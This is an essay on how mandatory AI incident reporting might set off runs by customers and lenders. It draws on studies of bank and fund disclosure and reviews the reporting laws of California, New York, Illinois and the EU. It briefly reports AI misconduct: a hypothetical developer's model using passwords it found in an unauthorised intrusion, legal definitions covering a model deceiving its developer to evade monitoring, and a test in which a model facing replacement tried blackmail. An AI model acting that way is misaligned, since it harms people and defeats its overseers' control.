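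Whether the savings are worthwhile depends on who else relies on the tests. The hospital software company may be content to test less, but its tests also protect hospital staff and patients, and might uncover a flaw that Aldwick has missed. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes a similar loss in banking. If published test results give traders less reason to investigate banks, market prices contain less private information, and supervisors who watch those prices learn less. Goldstein and Sapra still favour publication because they think it makes the financial system more stable. For Aldwick's customers, the effect should be strongest for tests that a report can replace. A report about stolen passwords, for example, can't replace a test of how well the model schedules nurses.

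### Managers and the next report

Reports also affect how a company's managers behave. Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues (2014) model a trade-off in financial reporting. More frequent reports discourage managers from investing in bad projects, but make them more likely to favour quick results over more valuable slow ones. Either effect can be larger, so the best frequency depends on the company.

The main evidence comes from the United States, where regulators required half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970. Vashishtha (2017) found that investment fell sharply when companies had to report more often. Accounting Today's *Researchers find quarterly reporting leads to corporate myopia* gives the annual cut as 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of total assets, roughly a fifth of the companies' investment, which averaged about 9 per cent of assets. The Cato Institute's *Too Much Information*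 cites the research as a reason to consider less frequent reporting.

Vashishtha judges short-sighted management to be a better explanation for the fall in investment than a beneficial cut in wasteful spending. *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* provides some experimental support for this. Frequent reporting made participants modestly more short-sighted and did not reduce overinvestment.

A manager can raise this quarter's profit by cutting research. Incident reports would instead tempt a developer to improve its record by looking for incidents less carefully, and these studies can't show how strong that temptation would be. Aldwick's engineer took two days to notice what the model was doing, and better monitoring would catch more such events. If Aldwick has to report each one, paying for that monitoring could make it look more dangerous than a rival that misses its own incidents.

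## What happened when financial firms' troubles were published

Nobody has measured how much an AI developer's customers and lenders care about doing what the others do, so the models can't predict how strongly these groups would react to an incident report. Some measurements do exist in finance, where governments and companies have often published bad news about banks, funds and borrowers. In a few cases, economists could compare firms whose troubles became public with similar firms whose troubles did not.

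### Lenders who learned nothing new

People usually learn bad news about a firm at the same time as they learn that others know it, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. *Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) reports a case in Argentina where the effect of others knowing came first.

Every month, Argentina's banks told a central bank registry how much each borrower owed and rated the borrower from 1 (safest) to 5. Other lenders could see these records only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total or had recently received a rating of 3 or worse. The registry set this limit because it sent out its data on magnetic tape, which was expensive. In April 1998 the central bank announced that it would switch to compact discs and share almost everyone's records, backdated to January. The change exposed the records of 540,000 firms and individuals.

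When the banks gave their January ratings, they believed other lenders wouldn't see them. After the announcement they knew that other lenders would, but the discs came late. The first, on 20 May, held about a quarter of January's records, and the records for January to March weren't complete until October. During those months, a bank that had given a firm a poor rating usually knew no more about the firm than before, only that the firm's other lenders would see the rating.

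Hertzberg and colleagues studied about a thousand firms, all with ratings of 1 or 2. They compared firms that owed between $175,000 and $200,000 with firms that owed between $200,000 and $225,000. Lenders could already see the records of the firms with the larger debts, so the announcement changed little for those firms.

Banks that had rated a firm 2 cut their lending to it by 15 per cent in the month after the announcement, relative to the comparison group, and by 30 to 40 per cent within five months. They did so only if the firm had other lenders, but even when all those lenders had rated the firm 1, so that the pessimistic bank would learn from the discs that the others had rated the firm more highly. Among firms rated 2, the chance of defaulting in the following month rose by 13 percentage points.

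The paper's model of two banks shows why a bank might do this. If both banks renew their loans, each gets the value of the firm's project. If only one renews, it gets that value minus a cost of disruption, and the bank that refuses gets what it can raise by selling its collateral. Suppose bank A values the project at 80, disruption would cost it 40, and its collateral is worth 60. While its poor rating of the firm is private, A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that bank B will refuse to renew. Renewing is then worth 80 − 0.2 × 40 = 72, which is more than 60, so A renews. Once A learns that B will see the rating, it might raise its estimate to 60 per cent. Renewing is then worth 80 − 0.6 × 40 = 56, so A sells the collateral, although it still values the project at 80.

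Other explanations fit the evidence less well. If banks had lent less because they expected to copy each other's research instead of doing their own, lending to firms with a single bank should also have fallen, and it didn't. The effect disappeared when the researchers assumed that the change had happened a year later, or that the limit had been $300,000. The first month wasn't a perfect test, because some records came out on 20 May. But different banks' lending to the same firm began to move together only in July, which suggests that few banks had learned much from each other before then.

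This is the best evidence that the publicity multiplier is greater than 1. It doesn't show how much greater, because nobody measured how much the banks had cut their lending when they first privately formed a poor opinion of the firm.

The banks also withdrew in a way that an outsider might not have noticed. After the announcement, sharp falls in a firm's debt were no more common than before, but sharp increases became much rarer. The banks seem to have let existing loans run while refusing to lend more when a firm ran short of cash. If Aldwick's bank did the same, it might renew the loan in six weeks and then refuse a request for more money in the spring.

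A year after the announcement, even firms with perfect ratings had 9 to 11 per cent less debt than they would otherwise have had. Hertzberg and colleagues think this is because any future bad news about these firms would now reach all their lenders at once. Firms responded by borrowing from about a tenth fewer banks. A duty to report incidents could likewise make lenders more cautious about an AI developer that had never had an incident.

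None of this shows that the registry did more harm than good. The firms in the study already had loans, while shared records may matter most to borrowers seeking their first. Hertzberg and colleagues draw no conclusion about lending as a whole, and they cite research finding more lending in countries with such registries.

### A list of borrowers in the newspaper

The poor ratings in Argentina were mild, and the lenders who reacted first had written those ratings themselves. By contrast, American depositors in 1932 read something about their banks that they hadn't known.

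The US government had set up the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) at the start of that year to lend to struggling banks and other firms. The RFC kept its borrowers' names secret and even used codes in its messages. In July, Congress required it to send a monthly list of new borrowers to the clerks of the House and Senate. President Hoover was ready to veto the bill until the Senate majority leader assured him that the names would stay confidential. On 22 August the House clerk, South Trimble, gave the names to the newspapers. He released four more lists by the end of January 1933.

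The first list came close to a random draw. Trimble had only the names of banks whose loans the RFC had approved between 21 and 31 July, so Anbil and Vossmeyer (2017), in *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*, argue that Trimble couldn't have selected banks by their condition. The later lists were less random because they also named the larger borrowers from earlier in the year.

*Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (Anbil, 2018) found that depositors withdrew more from the banks on the lists than from RFC borrowers left off them. *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer, 2016) reports, from an early draft of that research, that the named banks' ratio of deposits to assets fell by 5 to 7 per cent. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the one that brought down the small bank with a hundred depositors.

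Anbil and Vossmeyer used records from Alabama, Florida, Georgia and part of Tennessee to trace what the banks did next. The comparison group is 105 banks that borrowed only from the Federal Reserve, which kept its borrowers' names secret. The changes are in percentage points of total assets, and some banks belong to more than one group.

| Banks | Number | Change in loans | Change in bonds and securities |
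|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the newspaper | 55 | −15.3 | −9.8 |
| Went to the RFC after the first list | 98 | −5.5 | −5.2 |
| Stopped going to the RFC after the first list | 67 | about the same | −4.1 |

The named banks shrank the most, partly because depositors withdrew money, which forced the banks to sell securities and lend less. But banks that kept seeking RFC loans when they knew their names might be published were probably more desperate than the rest, so the second row overstates the effect of publicity.

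Publication also kept banks from asking for help. In the five states that Vossmeyer studied, first-time applications to the RFC averaged 3.45 a day before the first list and 0.60 a day afterwards. Total requests hardly fell, because banks that had already borrowed came back for more. In Vossmeyer's statistical model, the clearest drop comes at the first list, with little sign of one a month earlier, when Congress passed the reporting requirement. This timing suggests that the RFC had not simply run out of new banks to help. First-time applications roughly doubled once federal deposit insurance began in 1934, though they stayed well below their original level.

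Historians disagree about whether the lists did harm. Vossmeyer notes that an earlier study by James Butkiewicz found that publication undid the benefits of the RFC's loans, while one by Joseph Mason found positive effects.

It is also unclear whether depositors panicked. A bank on the list had needed help, and banks that never applied held more cash and bonds, so depositors had some reason to move their money. But the RFC had examined each borrower and approved it. It turned down about a fifth of the money that banks requested, and nobody published the names of the banks it refused, so the lists named only banks that had passed an inspection. Depositors could see that a bank had been in trouble, but not how much trouble or whether the loan had fixed it. Aldwick's hurried report has the same weakness.

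*Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), a draft of Anbil's paper, reports that the stigma faded for banks on the early lists after later lists named more banks. If so, this is evidence against the premise that more frequent reports make the overreaction worse, because being listed becomes less remarkable as the lists grow longer. This finding deserves less weight than the withdrawals because the abstract of the 2018 version no longer mentions it.

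### A published number with a penalty attached

The 1932 lists appeared against the government's wishes, whereas regulators require American money market funds to publish their weak points every day.

These funds take cash from investors, who can withdraw it at any time, and lend it for short periods. "Prime" funds lend mainly to banks and companies. After a run on prime funds in 2008, their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote rules that took effect in 2016. A fund could block withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge investors up to 2 per cent to withdraw, if its weekly liquid assets fell below 30 per cent of its holdings. Weekly liquid assets are those a fund can turn into cash within a week. The SEC's chair said the rules would reduce the risk of runs. Kara Stein, one of two commissioners who voted against them, warned that investors would rush to take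 their money out before a fund blocked withdrawals.

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, large investors withdrew $96 billion from prime funds in two weeks, about 30 per cent of their holdings. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found that less liquid funds lost more, and that withdrawals sped up as a fund approached the 30 per cent threshold for weekly liquid assets. On average, the funds lost about 3 per cent of their assets a day. A fund whose weekly liquid assets were one standard deviation lower lost about one percentage point a day more than it would have in normal times.

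Investors don't seem to have been simply leaving the funds with the least cash. Funds also had to publish the share of assets they could turn into cash within a day, a figure with no penalty attached. A worried investor should care about that figure even more, yet Li and colleagues found no sign that it drove withdrawals. They also found that in 2008, before the rule existed, withdrawals hadn't accelerated near 30 per cent. Finally, they used the maturity dates of each fund's holdings, which managers had settled before the crisis, to isolate changes in liquidity that withdrawals could not have caused. The main result held.

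The two figures were equally public, but investors ran only in response to the one that carried a consequence. Each investor had reason to fear the others' withdrawals, which used up liquid assets and brought the fund closer to a gate. Small investors also pulled money out of prime funds, but they took no more from funds near the threshold than from others, probably because few of them checked the figure, and a published figure doesn't work as a public signal for people who never look at it.

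The penalty is a better explanation of which funds suffered most than of the run as a whole. Prime funds had lost similar amounts in 2008, when there was no such rule. Only one fund fell below 30 per cent in 2020, and it never blocked withdrawals or charged a fee, though it closed later that year. We also can't tell what would have happened if the rule had existed but the figures had been secret. Investors might have run on every fund, because they couldn't have known which were close to 30 per cent.

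The Federal Reserve ended the run by lending banks money to buy the funds' assets, and the funds kept publishing their liquidity throughout. In the two weeks after the lending began on 23 March, the funds' daily flows improved by about 1.5 percentage points, and the least liquid funds improved the most. Offshore dollar funds, which held the same kinds of assets but couldn't use the programme, recovered more slowly. *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2022), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also concludes that the programme helped stop the run.

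In 2023 the SEC removed the gates and stopped tying fees to the 30 per cent line. It kept the daily disclosure and required the funds to hold more liquid assets. The SEC, the regulator with the most direct experience of a disclosure-related run, therefore concluded that the problem was the gates and fees rather than the disclosure.

### Better accounts and sudden announcements

Lists and thresholds are unusual events. Most of what depositors can learn about a bank comes from its regular accounts, which are more informative at some banks than at others.

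Chen, Goldstein and colleagues studied American commercial banks from 1994 to 2019 in *Bank Transparency and Deposit Flows* (2022). They found that uninsured deposits, the part of an account above the government guarantee, responded more strongly to a bank's performance when the bank was more transparent. The same pattern appeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts. Because the Act changed how much some banks disclosed for reasons unrelated to their own depositors, this result helps rule out the possibility that transparent banks simply attract customers who are quicker to move their money.

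More responsive depositors may be moving their money from badly run banks to well-run ones, as supporters of disclosure hope, rather than panicking. But a bank whose deposits move with every quarter's results has less stable funding, and deposits make up 70 per cent of bank funding, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Transparency at Banks Changes Deposit Flows*. Chen and colleagues find that transparency is also linked to the interest banks pay, how they fund their investments, and their profits. They treat the effect on depositors as a potential drawback of transparency, to weigh against its benefits.

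Share prices can inform depositors about a bank's condition faster than its published accounts can. Ordoñez, Shahrabi and a co-author (2025) used confidential, high-frequency deposit records and found that deposits were less stable at banks that had both listed shares and many uninsured depositors. This pattern suggests a feedback loop between share prices and withdrawals, of the kind that Angeletos and Werning's model predicts.

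Silicon Valley Bank had both listed shares and many uninsured depositors. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and needed to raise new capital. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The announcement contained new information, but anyone who had read the bank's accounts could have seen for months that rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds. The announcement showed all the depositors the problem at the same time, and many of them were technology companies that shared investors and talked to each other.

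The trouble then spread to USDC, a one-dollar stablecoin issued by Circle. Late on 10 March, Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank. Even if Circle had lost all $3.3 billion, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per token, yet the token fell below 88 cents the next day. Some sellers may have needed cash over a weekend when banks were shut, but others must have feared that other holders would cash out before them. On 12 March the US government promised to repay all of the bank's depositors in full, and the token soon returned to a dollar.

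Circle's disclosure was precise, prompt and, as far as anyone has shown, correct. It still set off a fall in the price of Circle's stablecoin that was larger than the worst loss it described. We don't know whether the price would have fallen less if Circle had said nothing. Everyone knew that the bank had failed and that Circle used it, and holders who had to guess how much Circle kept there might have guessed more than the true amount.

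### When officials kept quiet, and when they gave a verdict

If publicity can start a run, officials might stop one by withholding the figures. New York's banks tried this long before the Federal Reserve existed. In normal times their clearing house, an association through which they settled payments among themselves, published each member's condition every week. In panics it published only the members' combined figures, according to *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018), a history by the economists Gary Gorton and Ellis Tallman. It also lent to members that were short of cash, kept the borrowers' names secret, and made all the members jointly responsible for the loans.

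Depositors could then judge only the group, so no single bank stood out as the one to run on. Secrecy alone might not have worked, because people who know that some bank is in trouble, but not which one, may withdraw from all of them. Shared liability gave them a reason not to. Because the clearing house used secrecy and shared liability together, its history can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

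New York accidentally created a cleaner test in 1933. After a national bank holiday, when the government closed every bank in the country, the state's regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years. The federal regulator kept publishing those of national banks in the same state. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state banks lost significantly fewer deposits than the national banks in 1933. The difference disappeared in 1934, when federal deposit insurance began.

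That comparison is a good argument for silence in a crisis, but it doesn't show whether silence protected sound banks or unsound ones. Silence would have hurt depositors who stayed with a failing state bank because they couldn't see its accounts. The two kinds of bank also differed in size, supervisors and customers. Still, the gap closed when depositors no longer had a reason to care about the figures, which is consistent with the figures having caused it.

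In the same year, officials also calmed depositors by giving them more information. After the bank holiday, the government reopened banks in stages, starting with those it judged sound. More than 11,000 of the country's roughly 18,000 banks reopened within weeks, and another 1,500 over the next three months. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found that banks that reopened quickly received more deposits than those that reopened a few weeks later. Depositors could infer from an early reopening that an inspector had examined the bank and approved it. They could have drawn a similar conclusion from the RFC's lists, but the news that the bank had needed money obscured it.

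The 2009 stress tests are the best-known example of a calming disclosure. During the financial crisis, American regulators estimated how much the country's 19 largest banks would lose in a deeper recession, and on 7 May they published the results for each bank by name. Ten of the banks needed more capital, about $75 billion between them. The Treasury had promised to supply any capital they couldn't raise privately. No run followed, and within months most of the ten had raised what they needed from private investors.

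European regulators published their own test of 91 banks in July 2010. The results were mostly good but reassured few people, because readers had reason to doubt them. Only seven banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion, a figure many investors found too small to believe. The test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but left out most of those they planned to keep. Ireland's two largest banks passed, yet four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of the country's banks.

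The calm in the United States may not have been due to publication alone. The tests covered all the biggest banks, so there was no comparison group. Bank shares had been recovering since early March, two months before the results, and the government was supporting the banks in several other ways. The difference between the two tests still suggests that people respond to a disclosure's credibility as well as to whether it sounds good. If a developer files only reassuring reports, they may do little to help it when it needs them.

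Goldstein and Sapra accept that outsiders learn things from stress tests that they couldn't learn otherwise, and that publishing the results lets markets discipline banks and lets the public check on supervisors. Their review also describes four drawbacks. One not yet discussed here is that disclosure can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose two banks each have an even chance of needing extra money next year. Both would be safer if they agreed to help each other if only one needed it. But if a published test shows which bank will need the money before they sign, the sound bank has no reason to sign, and disclosure has prevented a useful agreement without making either bank stronger.

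The other costs are short-sighted management, overreaction and less private research. Goldstein and Sapra's overall support for publication depends on how these costs compare with the gain in stability, and no study of the episodes described here measures both.

### What separates the runs from the recoveries

The table compares the main cases. It leaves out the New York clearing house and the state banks of 1933, where officials withheld figures, and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed before anyone could cover its shortfall.

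| Case | What people learned | What happened to a firm that looked weak | Outside money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC lists, 1932 | Which banks had borrowed | No formal consequence | More RFC loans, at the risk of more publicity | Named banks lost more deposits |
| Bank holiday, 1933 | Which banks officials thought sound | It stayed closed for longer | Government capital and emergency currency | Early reopeners gained more deposits |
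| Argentina, 1998 | How other lenders rated a firm | No formal consequence | None | Lenders cut credit before seeing the ratings |
| US stress tests, 2009 | How much capital each bank lacked | It had to raise capital | The Treasury promised to fill any gap | Markets recovered |
| European stress tests, 2010 | That nearly every bank had passed | It had to raise capital | Varied by country | Doubts continued |
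| Money market funds, 2020 | How liquid each fund was | It could block withdrawals | None until 23 March | A run, then a recovery |
| USDC, 2023 | How much was in a failed bank | No formal consequence | None until 12 March | A fall, then a recovery |

New information is not always safer than publicity alone, even though it can help people make better choices. Circle's disclosure and the RFC's lists were both news, and people still ran. Argentina gives the opposite view some support, because lenders there cut credit without learning anything new. The disclosures that calmed people answered the question that had frightened them. Depositors in 1933 wanted to know whether a bank was sound, and investors in 2009 wanted to know how large the banks' capital shortfall was. The RFC's lists led depositors to question whether a bank was sound without giving them the answer. Aldwick's first report has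 the same problem. A second report that identifies the cause and describes the repair has a better chance of calming people.

Both groups include cases with published thresholds. A threshold can calm people or set off a run, depending on whether crossing it leaves those who stay better or worse off. In the American stress tests, regulators named the banks that missed the pass mark. Those banks would then get more capital, which made other people's money safer and gave depositors less reason to leave. When a money market fund crossed its threshold, investors might be locked in, so they had reason to leave beforehand. If a certain class of incident report obliged Aldwick to suspend its model, customers would likewise have reason to move before the report arrived.

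The evidence on outside money is the most consistent. When the Federal Reserve supported the money market funds, investors calmed down although the funds still published the same figures. USDC recovered when the government protected the deposits behind it, although Circle had nothing more reassuring to disclose about its exposure. In 1934, deposit insurance closed the gap between New York's state and national banks. None of these recoveries required secrecy. RFC loans didn't help much in 1932, because a bank that sought another loan risked being named in the newspaper again.

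We can't tell from these cases how often disclosure causes a run, because economists tend to study dramatic episodes rather than banks that published poor results and kept their depositors. The studies of Argentina, the RFC lists and the New York state banks all have comparison groups, and in all three, publicity cost firms money. The best-known success, the 2009 stress tests, has no comparison group, so the evidence that disclosure helped there is weaker. Publicity probably does make creditors react more strongly, but we know less about how often a good disclosure can overcome this.

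Even in the studies with comparison groups, it is hard to tell a panic run from a justified one. The evidence from Argentina comes closest to separating the two. Fewer than 4 per cent of the firms there would normally have defaulted, so when the default rate among firms with a poor rating rose by 13 percentage points in a single month, the additional defaults probably included firms that would have survived if their banks had kept lending, though nobody followed the individual firms to find out.

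Nearly everyone who ran in these cases was a creditor, so the evidence applies more directly to Aldwick's bank than to the hospital software company. The software company also has no equivalent of deposit insurance, because no public body has promised to keep Aldwick's model running if Aldwick fails.

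## Which AI safety reports the public sees

In the financial cases, the people who ran had seen the bad news or knew that others soon would. The argument about AI developers similarly depends on its third premise, that mandatory reports reach people as public signals. That premise is false for incident reports under current laws. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents to officials, but none of these laws requires officials to publish individual reports. The premise is closer to the truth for some other documents that developers must publish, and for the disclosures that securities law requires from companies with public shareholders.

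### What a developer has to report

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the definition in its analysis of the bill. Any of four events qualifies:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
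- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside tests meant to provoke such behaviour, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

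Aldwick's incident probably doesn't qualify. Nobody died or was injured, and a model that uses passwords it has found isn't deceiving its developer unless it also hides what it is doing. Even then, the incident would have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Aldwick may have filed its report as a precaution, but the law probably didn't require it. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 also fell below the threshold, and the public heard about it anyway.

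An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. The committee's analysis lists the changes, including one that limited certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. This excluded some near misses, from which customers can learn a good deal about what a model might do next. The law also doesn't count a fall in the value of a company's shares as damage to property, so if a run cut Aldwick's value by $10 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold.

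New York and Illinois copied the four-part definition almost word for word. Such agreement is unusual. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions and on what the rules should cover.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents", which include a single death, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. The Act presumes that this duty applies to a model if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, so Aldwick's two-day intrusion might well be reportable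 in Europe.

### Who receives the reports

| Law | In force from | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | Officials' summary of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly and anonymised, from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly and anonymised, from 1 January 2028 |
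| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, as in New York | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | Yearly and anonymised, by 1 January 2029 |
| European Union, AI Act | August 2025 | 2 to 15 days, under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | No yearly summary required |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In Europe, the Code gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

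A Californian report can be very short. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. The law therefore doesn't require developers to explain the cause or the repair, which would do the most to calm worried customers. The European Code calls for the cause, updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

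Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the confidential portal where developers and members of the public file reports. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get one through a records request. CalMatters (2025), a California news organisation, reports that legislators and the governor may see them, though possibly with parts blacked out.

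This confidentiality fits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way for the government to gather evidence about AI risks before it writes further rules. California still has to decide how to triage the incident reports it receives, and *Trust but Verify* urges the state to make sure that developers give it enough information about serious incidents. The report also predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential as models improve. If so, the Office of Emergency Services will receive more incident reports each year, but the public will still get one annual summary.

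The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California's list of reports that agencies must submit to the legislature showed no summary filed. The list has a column for a link to each report, so the public will probably be able to read the summary. The summary will leave out developers' names and anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

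An anonymous summary gives customers little reason to leave any particular developer. Suppose there are five frontier developers and the summary reports one serious incident. With no other information, the hospital software company should put the chance that it happened at Aldwick at one in five, the same as for the rival it might move to, so it gains nothing by switching. The summary might still persuade it to use less frontier AI altogether. New York's clearing house relied on similar summaries in panics, but its members also shared liability, and AI developers don't. Anonymity could also fail if rumours already pointed to Aldwick, because the summary would seem to confirm them to everyone reading it that day.

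The summaries will also be out of date. An incident in California on 2 January 2027 needn't appear in one until January 2028, and a similar incident in Illinois needn't appear until January 2029. By then Aldwick will probably have replaced the model.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. She had reportedly threatened to veto the original or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise took much of its wording from California's law. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked departure from that law. The Act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so most large developers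 will have to meet the shorter deadline from January, and their first accounts of incidents will be rougher. If only officials read these accounts, customers can't overreact to them unless one leaks.

New York keeps reports slightly more confidential than California does. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a report remains exempt from public records requests after the office passes it to another part of government. California's SB 53 has no matching sentence. But New York's new office can write rules, so the state might be able to require more publication without passing another law.

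Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties start only in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Incident reports filed under it are as confidential as those filed in California.

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to report incidents. Senator Maria Cantwell had proposed a federal framework by October 2026. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal law should override state rules because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. After the November elections, he noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that members of the new Congress want to regulate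 AI, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

Even a federal rule that left the state laws in place could change who sees the reports. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict, even if developers send California nothing under that rule. New York would still require copies. Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. If developers took up these options, the federal rule's confidentiality terms would matter more than the states', and a federal rule that made individual reports public would immediately make the third premise true.

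### What developers have to publish

SB 53 makes some documents public. A large frontier developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must post a safety framework on its website explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with its reasons for the change. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois have similar rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, recommends starting with mandatory transparency because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

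These documents are public signals, and the transparency reports can be frequent. A developer that releases six models in a year publishes six of them, while the state publishes one summary of incidents. But transparency reports are biased towards good news, because a developer publishes one only after deciding that the model is fit for release. Customers who know this will discount a favourable report, much as investors discounted the European stress tests of 2010.

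A transparency report can still contain alarming news. In May 2025, before SB 53 passed, Anthropic published a long safety document about its model Claude Opus 4. It described a test in which the model, facing replacement, tried to blackmail a fictional engineer. News organisations around the world reported the test. Anthropic's sales kept rising that year, but demand for AI was growing so fast that this is only weak evidence that the coverage drove away no customers.

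The public learns least about what happens inside the companies. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California's legislators first planned to make these assessments public, but according to the committee's analysis, they dropped this requirement and made the summaries confidential. Aldwick's model went wrong on a task inside the company, so the public would see neither the incident report nor the latest assessment of that kind of risk.

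The closest thing to a bank stress test will come from Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers there to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, they must publish a summary of its findings and a redacted copy. The report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency. It will name the developer and give an outsider's verdict, neither of which the incident summaries do. But the auditor checks only compliance with these requirements, so a developer with a dangerous model or weak finances could pass, and a developer could fail over paperwork. Customers who treat the result as a general safety score would be relying on a much less precise signal than they think. California's legislators had planned audits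 from 2030 but removed them from the bill.

### How a confidential report could get out

The 1932 lists of borrowers reached the newspapers through a clerk in Congress, despite a promise of secrecy. AI safety reports can also reach legislators, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The two offices must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security, but the provision doesn't forbid legislators from discussing the reports they receive.

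The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing a report to a journalist, a report with ten readers has about a 10 per cent chance of getting out. If all 120 members of California's legislature received it, the chance would be about 70 per cent. A leak would also give the public the worst version of the news, because the first report is the most hastily written. If the developer never amended it, no later version would explain what went wrong.

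The whistleblower reports that SB 53 protects don't go directly to the public. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would include the researcher on Aldwick's safety team. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Whistleblowers' reports to the state are also exempt from records requests. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers, so the researcher would risk more by talking to a journalist, though other laws might offer some protection.

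Even so, journalists might hear of some incidents before the state does. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check whether developers comply, so enforcement has to rely on press coverage, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. If Aldwick wrongly decided that an incident didn't qualify, officials might first learn of it from a news story.

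Developers can also announce incidents themselves. Whether they gain by it depends partly on how likely a leak is. Suppose customers would put Aldwick's condition at 56 if they heard nothing, at 50 if Aldwick gave a full account of the incident, and at 30 if they learned of it from a leak. If q is the chance of a leak, keeping quiet gives an average of

56(1 − q) + 30q

This falls below 50 once q exceeds about 23 per cent, which would take 27 readers who each have a 1 per cent chance of leaking. A confidential report that is read by enough people in government could therefore push a developer into publishing, and the developer's account would probably be more complete than a leaked one.

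Customers have some reason to believe such an account, because California, New York and Illinois all forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, and the same for a first violation in New York and Illinois. That is no more than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, so the prohibition is a weak guarantee when the developer fears losing a large share of its customers. It also doesn't apply to statements a developer makes reasonably and in good faith, which would cover many optimistic early accounts.

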